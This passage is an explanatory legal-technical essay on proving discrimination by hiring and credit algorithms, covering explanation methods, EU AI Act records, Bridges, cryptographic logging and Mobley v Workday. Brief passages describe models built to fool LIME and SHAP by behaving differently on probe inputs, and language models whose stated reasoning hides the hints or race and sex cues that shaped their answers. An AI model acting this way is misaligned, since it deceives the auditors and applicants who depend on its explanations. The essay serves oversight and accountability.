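Suppose she spent the two years on maternity leave, with two children born close together. The group disadvantage is then easy to show. She may also have a claim that the employer cannot defend with business reasons, because EU and British law treat penalising a woman for maternity leave much like direct discrimination. The employer could test whether the model does this by relabelling the two years as travel. If the score stays at 61, the model probably penalises any break. If it rises to 66, the model penalises the maternity leave.

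The counterfactual does not help the employer justify the deduction, because it contains no evidence that people who take breaks do the job worse. If the employer had records showing that technicians make more mistakes in their first month back, it would have to explain why it didn't offer them a short refresher course.

The score of 66 also depends on what "without the break" means. If the employer only deletes the gap, her experience stays the same. If it fills the gap with two years of work, she might score 69, but some of the extra points would come from the added experience. The employer should therefore disclose the altered CV along with the score. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a more general remedy, a card that helps people interpret an explanation and is backed by mathematical guarantees.

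### Explanations the deployer can choose among

The employer could also tell the claimant that she would have been shortlisted with the certificate. This is true, since her CV scores 67 with the certificate added, but the explanation leaves out the break. The court's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet* does not specify which changes to her data the employer has to report.

Attribution leaves the employer a similar choice, because it explains her score by comparison with a reference applicant. Suppose the employer picks a shortlisted applicant who has the certificate and, like her, took a two-year break. Their scores differ by six points, and the method assigns all six to the certificate and none to the break. The arithmetic is correct, but because both applicants took a break, the comparison can't show how the break affected her score, which is what she would most want to know.

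Shanklin and colleagues show how a credit notice can omit an important factor even without such a manoeuvre. They examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a notice. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method divides the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would have lowered the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

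An employer may respond that it has tested whether its explanations are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what the model did. But the tests can also give conflicting results. Suppose a model deducts five points from anyone who has had a career break or a part-time job. An applicant has had both, but the explanation names only the break. One common test keeps the named feature and removes the others. The deduction remains, so the explanation passes. Another test removes only the named feature. The deduction remains again, so this time the explanation fails. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests, and a third that checks predicted changes in the score, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

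The methods also differ in stability. LIME depends on a random sample of altered copies, so its explanation can change from one run to the next. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME on artificial data.

A dishonest deployer can also design a model to mislead explanation tools. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless feature when they received the artificial-looking inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations often pointed to the harmless feature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that an explanation offered as proof of fairness may be "evidence only that the explanation was generated".

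A court can limit this freedom without understanding the software. It can ask for every change that would, on its own, have put the claimant above the cut-off, which in the example would reveal both the break and the certificate. It can also ask why the employer chose its reference applicant, and whether it did so before the dispute. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the standard for approval, and one of the official examples for American lenders supports this approach. An applicant who scored just over 65 is a better comparison for this claimant than one of the highest scorers.

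### Reasons written by language models

Companies have begun to use language models to put such explanations into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a loan refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from SHAP values. The letter says that the applicant's estimated credit risk was 70%, well above the 25% limit, mainly because the requested loan ran for 48 months when approved applicants averaged about 18. It reproduces the values, directions and ranking of the SHAP results without error. But if the SHAP values misrepresent the credit model, the letter repeats the error in a more persuasive form.

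An explanation can give a correct reason for a decision and still be poor advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 language models on 420 decisions under fixed rules, such as those for food assistance and public housing. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing both because it had too much money and because it owned a suitable home. A model mentioned only the money. If the family spent some of it and applied again, the home would still disqualify them.

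For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete, correct reason for a refusal with several reasons, the person would still have been refused even if everything the explanation mentioned had changed. The strongest models did much better, giving explanations that could lead to a different result in 92% to 99% of such refusals. But they were given the rules, and the experiment did not test whether a language model can report what caused its own decision.

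Older experiments tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers, and often they did not. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added hints towards wrong answers to questions for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned the hints. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

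In 2025, Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring. They gave language models realistic instructions and CVs that differed in the candidate's apparent race or sex. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign that race or sex had affected the decision.

Newer models may explain their decisions more accurately, but an employer would have to show this for the model it used. Until it does, a tribunal should give little weight to a language model's statement that it rejected someone for lack of experience. The results of running the CV many times with a different name are better evidence. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in legal settings an unfaithful explanation can look principled while concealing bias.

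### Models simple enough to read

An employer can avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. Suppose a scorecard deducts 5 points for a two-year break and adds 6 for the certificate. The claimant's CV would score 72 with the certificate and without the break, instead of the 74 in the table. The order of the changes would no longer matter, and she could see the deduction for the break whichever reference applicant the employer chose.

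Explanation software also works well on such models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that SHAP recovers the weights of a model that simply adds up the effects of its features, and that LIME does so for a plain weighted sum. It conjectures that a model with useful local explanations for every person must already be simple. If so, these tools are most reliable on simple models, which people need the least help to understand.

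A readable model can still be unlawful. Kelly-Lyth gives the example of a paper form that deducts five points for attending a girls' school. Because the rule is fully readable, the claimant would know exactly what to challenge, and the employer would know what it had to justify.

The employer can test the usual objection, that simple models predict less accurately, by training a scorecard on the same data and comparing the two shortlists, as it would when searching for a less discriminatory model. If the scorecard finds almost as many good technicians, accuracy is a weak reason for preferring the opaque model.

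A scorecard for CVs has another difficulty, because a person or program must first turn the text into numbers. A language model reading the claimant's CV might record four years of relevant experience and ignore three years of part-time work. She could understand the scorecard and still miss the mistake, because it is in the input. The employer should give her the recorded fields as well as the points, so that she can compare them with her CV.

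## Documents, logs and proof of which model decided

The employer can give the claimant the recorded fields only if it kept them, and most of the tests it might want to run also depend on old records. For example, to score her CV again with a man's name, it needs the CV, the settings and the model that made the decision, and all three may be more than a year old by the time of a hearing.

### Why earlier records carry more weight

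Once the claimant has complained, the employer knows which result would help it. It can analyse its figures in several ways and show the tribunal only the most favourable result. Suppose the model lowers women's selection rate by 4 percentage points compared with equally qualified men, and each analysis has a standard error of 2 points (roughly what the example's 2,000 applications would give). A single analysis would show a gap of less than 1 point about 7% of the time. If the employer ran ten independent analyses, at least one would show a gap that small about half the time. Analyses of the same applications overlap, so the real chance is lower, but the tribunal may not know how many the employer tried.

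An audit that the employer ordered in January, with the method fixed in advance, largely avoids this problem because the employer did not yet know what it would need to prove.

American courts have long been wary of evidence that a party produced for a dispute. In *Palmer v Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement its driver had given after a collision. The driver had since died. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as an ordinary business record, because such statements are mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading". In *Albemarle*, where mill officials carried out the validation study shortly before trial, the Court said such studies need to be examined "with great care".

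A later analysis still has the advantage that it can cover the applicants in the dispute, whereas the January audit covered other people. The employer is in the best position if it kept the inputs and the model and analyses them by a method it chose before anyone complained.

### What each record can prove

In an impact assessment, a deployer considers whom a system might harm before using it. It can show that the employer thought about career breaks and planned to test whether the model penalised them, but it contains no evidence of what the model did. The claimant will look for text copied from a template and promises the employer didn't keep. If the employer identified the risk and never ran the test, the assessment helps the claimant. In Britain, the assessment may also make it harder for the employer to argue that indirect discrimination was unintentional.

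The vendor's technical file describes how the vendor built and tested the system. It can prove what data the vendor used and how men and women fared in its tests. But the vendor chose those tests and has a financial interest in good results.

A record of the cut-off could be as simple as an email saying "65 gives us about 500 names, which is all we can interview." If the employer sent it before comparing scores by sex, it is good evidence that the results for women did not influence the choice of cut-off. The same email shows that nobody asked whether people who scored 64 would do the job badly, which would hurt the employer in a court that applies *Lanning*.

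Decision logs are usually the best evidence of what happened to each CV, but the claimant can attack gaps in them. If the log has 1,960 entries for 2,000 applicants, she will want to know who the other 40 were. A log that records only scores also can't show whether the software misread her CV.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties in the table to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and credit systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

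| Duty | Who has it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Vendor | Complete it before selling the system and keep it up to date |
| Logs | Vendor and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Keep them for at least six months |
| Proper use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance | Complete it before first use and notify the supervising authority |

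The technical file will be useful because the vendor has to write it before any dispute arises. The European Commission's *Annex 4* lists its contents, which include measures of potentially discriminatory impacts and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. The vendor must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act.

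The logging duty is weaker. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. A recruitment vendor must log what is relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. It could argue that this doesn't include every field its software extracted from every CV.

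The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a legal dispute. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers have to keep only the logs under their control, and they may control none if the model runs on the vendor's servers. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the same six-month minimum for vendors. An employer that deletes everything as soon as the law allows could destroy the log that would have cleared it. Data protection law prevents employers from keeping rejected applicants' CVs forever, but they can reasonably keep them until the time limit for claims has passed, and for longer once someone complains.

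A private employer like the one in the example normally won't have to write a fundamental-rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, a city council using the same model would have to write one describing the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them and what the council would do if those risks materialised.

Older systems whose design does not change significantly are exempt from these duties too, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the amendment's preamble, the vendor may keep selling new copies of an unchanged model. An employer that buys such a copy in 2028 may therefore receive no technical file unless its contract requires one.

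The amendment also allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. So an employer may have to keep the test's code and results but delete the data an outsider would need to repeat the test. Sex is not classed as sensitive data, so the woman's case is easier to document than one about race.

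A missing log would breach the EU AI Act, but it would not prove that the employer discriminated. Kgomosotho (2025) concludes in *Analysing the EU AI Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination* that the Act's technical approach limits it to supporting existing discrimination law.

### Workforce reports in the United States

In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to end a set of reports dating back to 1966. Private employers with at least 100 employees must report each year how many people they employ in each type of job, by sex and by race or ethnicity. Unions, schools, universities and local governments file similar reports. The agency argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to avoid enforcement, and may violate the Constitution. It accepted comments until 24 August.

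The proposal would also end the duty to keep records for these reports, but EEOC investigators could still ask for an employer's records after someone files a charge. The annual report counts employees, not rejected applicants, so it would not include the figures 300 and 210. The report could show that few of the employer's technicians are women, and it is more useful as evidence because the employer filed it before any dispute. Employers that stop counting their staff would also lose this evidence, even if it would have helped them.

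### Bridges v South Wales Police

A British case shows what can happen when a deployer has no such evidence of its own. South Wales Police ran a trial in which cameras scanned the faces of passers-by and software compared them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the trial. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider how their policies might affect people with protected characteristics. Bridges also won on privacy and data protection grounds.

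The force relied on a police officer's review of 290 alerts. The software had wrongly matched 124 of the 188 men who triggered an alert (66%) and 84 of the 102 women (82%). The officer reported that he had seen no bias. Some of the women's false alerts came from two people on the watchlist whose generic features matched many faces.

These percentages can't show whether the software was biased, because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past without triggering an alert. If the cameras had scanned 124,000 men and 84,000 women, the false-alert rate would have been one in 1,000 for both, but if they had scanned only 42,000 women, the women's rate would have been twice the men's. The force had deleted the other faces almost immediately to protect people's privacy. The court accepted that the force could not have kept them, but said that the software might still have a built-in bias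 "which needs to be tested".

The vendor's evidence was not enough. One of its managers stated that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but the vendor treated the exact make-up of the data as a trade secret. The court noted that the force had obtained this statement only in response to the claim. It thought the vendor's secrecy "may be understandable", but the force could not delegate its duty and had never checked the software itself or had it checked independently.

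The equality duty in *Bridges* concerns how an authority makes decisions, so a police force could breach it even with fair software, or comply by making careful enquiries and still end up with a biased system. Bridges did not have to raise a presumption of discrimination to shift the burden of proof, and the court did not find that the software was biased. It granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. Gowling WLG's *Facial recognition R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* points out that private organisations do not have the equality duty, though they may have it when they carry out public functions.

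The reasoning about secrecy still matters to a private employer. If the employer has the burden of persuasion and the vendor won't release the evidence, the employer may fail to prove its case.

The expert for Bridges thought someone would have to examine the training data to rule out bias. Examining the data would help explain a bias, but a deployer can look for one by testing the finished software. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory did this for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police, using volunteers and a later version of the software. It found no significant difference in false alerts by race or sex at the recommended match threshold, but more false alerts for Black people at lower thresholds. The police therefore need a record of the threshold they used as well as the laboratory's report.

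### Could the reviewer disagree?

South Wales Police also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify strangers, and that the officer's check did not excuse the force from finding out whether the software was biased.

Human review can be better evidence than that if the deployer can show the reviewer had a real choice. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that deployers tend to offer an organisation chart as evidence. It recommends a named reviewer with authority to decide, a rule for when to step in, a way to escalate problems, and a record of what happened. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly criticises ordinary logs for recording inputs, outputs and model versions but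 not how anyone exercised oversight.

Suppose the employer had asked a recruiter to review all 1,490 rejections. If the log shows that she approved them in one eight-hour day, she spent an average of 19 seconds on each, which is hardly enough to read a CV. If she reversed none of them, the log alone can't show whether the model was always right or she approved its decisions without checking them.

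The employer could test whether the recruiter or the score determines the outcome by giving her 100 of the rejected CVs, mixed with some from the shortlist, without the scores. If she would shortlist 20 of the rejected applicants, but reverses only one in 100 rejections when she can see the score, the score is determining the outcome. The employer should also check what happens to recruiters who disagree with the score. A recruiter who has to write a page of reasons for each reversal, and none for an approval, will probably reverse very few.

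A recruiter's reversals of the model's decisions can also discriminate. If the recruiter accepted 40 of the 700 men and 20 of the 790 women the model had rejected, the selection rates would become 34% for men and 23% for women, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would fall from 0.70 to 0.68. The rates at which she reversed rejections of men and women would differ by about three standard errors. The reversals would show that she could disagree with the model, but the claimant could challenge them as a separate practice.

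### Which version made the decision?

A test of the wrong version may prove nothing about the claimant's score. Suppose she applied in June, and the vendor has these records:

| Version | In use | Selection-rate ratio in the vendor's test |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | January to April | 0.91 |
| 3.1 | May to August | No test |
| 3.2 | From September | 0.88 |

The two good results make it somewhat more likely that version 3.1 was acceptable, but the vendor may have replaced it after four months because something was wrong with it. If the vendor kept a copy, it can test version 3.1 now. Otherwise, the employer can only argue that the versions were similar.

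Updates are common. The vendor in *Bridges* typically released a new algorithm every year. Xenidis (2025) reports in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* that campaigners who requested the French benefits fund's scoring code received code for former models and censored lists of variables, but not the current model's code. Old code can help prove past discrimination, but the current model may discriminate more or less than its predecessors.

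The AI Act requires the technical file to state the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, according to Springlex's *Annex IV Technical documentation referred to in Article 11(1)*. But a label such as "3.1" doesn't identify everything that can change a score. The employer also needs to record the version of the program that extracts fields from CVs, the settings, the cut-off, and any instructions to a language model. A vendor could fix a fault in the extraction program and change many scores without changing the model's version number.

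### Fingerprints and commitments

The vendor can identify a model file more reliably with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the whole file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. If the audit report and the claimant's log entry contain the same fingerprint, the auditor tested the file identified in the log.

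But the employer could have written that log entry long after the decision. To rule this out, it can send the fingerprint of its log to an independent timestamping service every evening. If each entry also includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, and the log no longer matches what the service received.

The employer can also let the claimant check that her entry is in the log without showing her anyone else's. It combines the fingerprints of the 2,000 entries in pairs, keeps combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint remains, and publishes that one. She needs only 11 other fingerprints, 352 bytes in all, to recompute the published one from her own entry.

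A cryptographic commitment works in a similar way for information the employer wants to keep secret for now. Before scoring anyone, the employer could commit to a cut-off of 65 by publishing a fingerprint of it. The fingerprint of "65" alone wouldn't keep the cut-off secret, because anyone could compute the fingerprints of all the numbers from 0 to 100 and see which matched. So the employer combines the cut-off with a long random number before computing the fingerprint. Later it reveals both numbers, and anyone can check that they produce the published fingerprint.

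A claimant's expert would know that commitments have limits. A dishonest employer could commit to ten different cut-offs and later reveal the one that suits it, unless it has to register them all in one place. And if the system records a false score at the moment of decision, the timestamp proves only when that score was recorded.

### Proving something about a secret model

The fingerprint in the log also doesn't prove that this file produced the claimant's score. The simplest way to check is for an independent expert to run the file on her CV and see whether it gives 61. If the vendor won't give the model to an expert, it may be able to use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model with this fingerprint gives her CV a score of 61, without revealing the model.

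Software makes the proof by turning the model's calculation into equations, committing to the values at each step, and responding to random checks on those values. A wrong value would almost certainly fail the checks. Extra randomness in the responses keeps them from revealing the model's weights.

Random questions work because checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Neural networks spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two tables, A and B, with 4,096 rows and columns each takes about 69 billion multiplications. To check a claimed result C, the checker can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

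A(Br) = Cr

This takes about 50 million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use related but more elaborate tests, in which the checker never sees the tables.

Creating a proof still takes far more computation than running the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a full calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in under 15 minutes on a graphics processor, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu and colleagues needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The largest open models now have around a trillion parameters, though many use only a fraction of them for each word.

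At 15 minutes each, proofs for all 2,000 applications would take one processor 500 hours, or about three weeks. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $1,000. A proof for the claimant's CV alone would cost about 50 cents, and proofs for all four versions of it, with and without the career break and the certificate, would cost $2. The computing cost is no longer a good reason to refuse such a proof for a model of that size. The larger expense would be adapting the software to the vendor's model and paying an expert to explain the result to a judge.

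Researchers have also proved statements about fairness. In *FairProof* (2024), Yadav and colleagues certified how far a person's data, including the protected characteristic, could change without changing the model's decision. Each person's proof took minutes for very small neural networks trained on data such as credit records. *OATH* (2024), by Franzese and colleagues, compares results between groups and handles networks with tens of millions of parameters. Its audit checks answers the provider actually gave to customers, so a provider that showed the auditor a fair model and used another would risk detection.

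A valid proof may not establish what the case requires. A vendor that chooses the test data can prove equal selection rates on applicants for whom the model happens to work well. A proof that the model ignores the field for sex does not rule out that it penalizes applicants who attended girls' schools. Many proof systems first convert the model's weights to whole numbers, so the proof concerns a slightly rounded copy of the model, and a score just below 65 could end up just above it.

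Most employers would find it easier to have the vendor store every version of the model with an independent custodian, and let an expert rerun the disputed one, than to use zero-knowledge proofs. Those proofs make more sense when the vendor has valuable secrets and thousands of people want to check their own results, because arranging confidential access for each person would be impractical.

### Hosted language models

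A decision is harder to preserve if the employer sends CVs to a language model on another company's servers. The company may change the model but keep the model's name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Different servers may also run different versions of supposedly the same model. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave outputs measurably different from those of the weights Meta had released.

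Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently. Companies often set language models to choose words partly at random, but answers can vary even when this is turned off. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one question 1,000 times to an open model with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server processed varying numbers of requests together, which changed the order in which it added numbers and therefore the rounding. After the researchers rewrote the code responsible, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of their code took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

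An employer that runs an open model on its own computers can therefore make its decisions repeatable at moderate cost. An employer that uses a hosted model should choose a dated version if the provider offers one, and save the full request, the settings, the model identifier and the complete answer. It should also run its bias tests while that version is still available, because it may be unable to test the version after the provider withdraws it.

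Suppose that in such a test each version of the CV is scored 100 times, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the claimant's version averages 64 while the version with a man's name averages 66. The standard error of the difference is about 0.42 points, so the gap is nearly five standard errors, which is strong evidence of a penalty. If the averages were equal, the 95% interval would be about ±0.8 points, and the employer could say that any average effect of the name on this CV was probably smaller than that.

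With an average score of 64 and that much variation across the same runs, her CV would reach the cut-off of 65 about 37% of the time. Random variation is not discrimination if it affects men and women equally, but an employer that has to justify the cut-off would also have to explain why it rejected her on a single run, when averaging several would have cost very little.

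## Access to evidence held by vendors and lawyers

In the shortlisting example, only the vendor can run the claimant's CV through the model a hundred times, though doing so would cost very little. The employer has the applications and the scores, while the vendor has the model, the training data and any bias tests. A tribunal may therefore ask the employer to prove something about software it has never examined. The vendor may offer only a letter saying that it found no bias, which neither the claimant nor the employer can check.

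If the woman sues only her would-be employer, the vendor is not a party to the case, and courts are more reluctant to order outsiders to hand over evidence. In one American lawsuit, an applicant sued the vendor instead.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company on 21 February 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later.

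Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, partly because it did not show that the anti-discrimination statutes covered Workday. He amended it, and on 12 July 2024 she allowed his disparate-impact claims to go ahead. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if its customers delegate to it a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, even if the vendor's software does that job.

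At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool knowing, but not telling them, that it screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if vendors could not be liable as agents, then apparently nobody would be liable.

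Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination and rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. Under her ruling, a vendor is not an agent if its software only applies criteria that the employer chose, as when an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age. Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so he still has to prove them.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025), Judge Lin let the plaintiff invite others to join his age discrimination claim against Workday. The group covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday had told her that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. The certification only allows people to be notified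 and to join. Workday can later ask her to break up the group if the evidence shows that its system does not work uniformly.

One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as strong, good, fair or low. Lin left the parties to work out which ratings count as a recommendation. She later added applicants screened with AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, and approved a plan for notifying people in December 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

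On 6 March 2026 Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age statute, a question on which courts have disagreed. Workday had pointed out that Congress failed to pass amendments covering applicants, but Lin found that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments, according to HR Dive. She dismissed some claims under California law and a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that nothing in the complaint suggested the software could detect those conditions.

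The plaintiffs amended their complaint again, now alleging that Workday ran its tools from California and that such tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed both sets of claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so Workday's liability does not depend on its customers' liability. She struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs had added it without permission.

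### What the plaintiffs could not get

Disparate-impact claims depend on statistics, but the plaintiffs had been slow to seek the data. When they asked for applicant data in 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) told both sides to submit arguments on whether Workday controlled it. The plaintiffs never submitted theirs, the court noted in a later order. They asked for the data again in April 2026.

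On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs the two things they most wanted. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe both holdings in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. First, she held that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data. A party only has to produce what it controls, which here meant data it had a legal right to obtain on demand. Under Workday's standard contract, customers own their data. The contract lets Workday disclose the data under a court order, but customers can ask a court to stop it.

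A year earlier, Lin had thought the same exception for court orders would probably let Workday identify the people to notify. Beeler decided that the exception did not give Workday control of the data.

The plaintiffs can still subpoena the employers. Workday suggested this, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). But some of the subpoenaed companies told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to find a solution together.

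A disparity can be hard to detect when the data is split among employers. If ten employers use the same model and each shortlists 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the gap at each employer is only 1.5 standard errors, but the gap in the pooled data is 4.6. A claimant who can get the figures from the vendor needs one order instead of ten subpoenas, each of which an employer can oppose by arguing that its own numbers prove nothing.

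Beeler also held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, covered Workday's bias tests, including the data, code and results. Workday stated that its lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, and that it had not sent the data to a regulator. Only people who needed the tests to give legal advice could see them.

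The plaintiffs argued that privilege protects communications, not facts, and that data scientists had written the code. Favro reports in *AI Governance* that Beeler accepted that the tests were relevant but thought the lawyers' selection of data could reveal their thinking. Favro contrasts this with two rulings that denied privilege. One concerned 31 documents a criminal defendant had made with the AI model Claude, and the other concerned a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs that was a business record.

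Beeler did order Workday to produce its own workforce reports and its records for the federal office that oversees government contractors. The EEOC has since proposed ending this kind of workforce report. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so the reports and records could show whether it knew of any disparities. They are a poor substitute for the customers' data because they cover only one employer. Lin upheld the order on 24 June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

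### Relying on a secret test

The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege over its bias testing by mentioning the tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because Workday had only referred to the tests' existence, and had done so outside the litigation. It would be different if Workday told the court that the tests showed no bias, because a party usually cannot rely on a privileged document and also withhold it from the other side. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, warns that a defendant who relies on favourable results puts the privilege over the underlying data at risk.

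Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that deliberately discloses privileged material in a federal case may also have to disclose other material on the same subject if fairness requires the court to consider them together. This rule matters most when a company has tested more than once. Suppose the vendor's lawyers ran a test in January and found that women's CVs scored three points lower than identical men's CVs. The claimant applied in March. The vendor changed the model in May, and a second test in June found no gap. If the vendor could disclose only the June test, the court would see a favorable result from a version of the model that never scored the claimant.

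The employer in the shortlisting example therefore gets very little from a vendor's privileged tests, because it has to persuade the court that its practice was justified and can't do that with results it has never seen. If the vendor shares the results, it may lose the privilege unless a court accepts that the two companies have a common legal interest. The employer needs at least one test that it is willing to show to the claimant, even if its lawyers also run others in private.

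CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate rights to their applicants' data and scores, to the results of any bias tests, and to the vendor's help in a lawsuit. An employer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It should also keep its own copy of the figures, since the reasoning in *Mobley* makes the vendor's customers the obvious target for subpoenas.

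Both of Beeler's holdings are defensible. A company that had to give claimants every unfavourable test might stop testing, and lawyers can give better advice if their clients are candid with them. Bussing observes that companies that look for problems may find them, but she still recommends regular audits, with a lawyer's help to protect the information if necessary. Privilege also leaves the facts open to discovery, so a company could not withhold the figures 300 and 210 just because a lawyer had asked for them.

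There are also good reasons to protect trade secrets. If applicants learned which phrases raised their scores, they could add them to their CVs whether or not they were true, and the model would become less useful to everyone. A competitor could copy a model from its weights, or approximate it by sending it enough queries. The 2,000 applications also contain private information about the other 1,999 applicants, most of whom have no part in the dispute.

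The two refusals cause difficulty in combination. The privilege ruling does limited harm if claimants can run their own tests, but for that they need applicant data and access to the model. Refusing to make the vendor produce the data is reasonable if the employers will produce it, but if the employers send claimants back to the vendor, claimants can get it from neither. Restricting tests to the people giving legal advice also makes it harder for engineers to use them to fix the model.

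In the latest account of the case, from August 2026, Workday had answered a fourth amended complaint and denied liability. No court had decided whether its tools put older, Black or disabled applicants at a disadvantage, whether it in fact acted as its customers' agent, or whether the applicants suing over age could continue as a group after a full review of the evidence. The privilege question could also come up again if Workday uses its tests to defend itself.

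### How companies resist disclosure

The plaintiffs' problem in *Mobley* is common, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026). The researchers reviewed lawsuits about AI and older automated systems and sorted companies' arguments against disclosure into two groups. The first is that the other side has not shown it needs the evidence, and the second is that producing it would reveal secrets, invade privacy or cost too much. Claimants often need the evidence itself to show why they need it. The researchers call this the "privatization of proof".

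Most of the cases illustrate the arguments but can't show how often those arguments succeed. The exceptions are the cases about TrueAllele, software that estimates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect. In all, someone sought its source code in 24 proceedings, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21.

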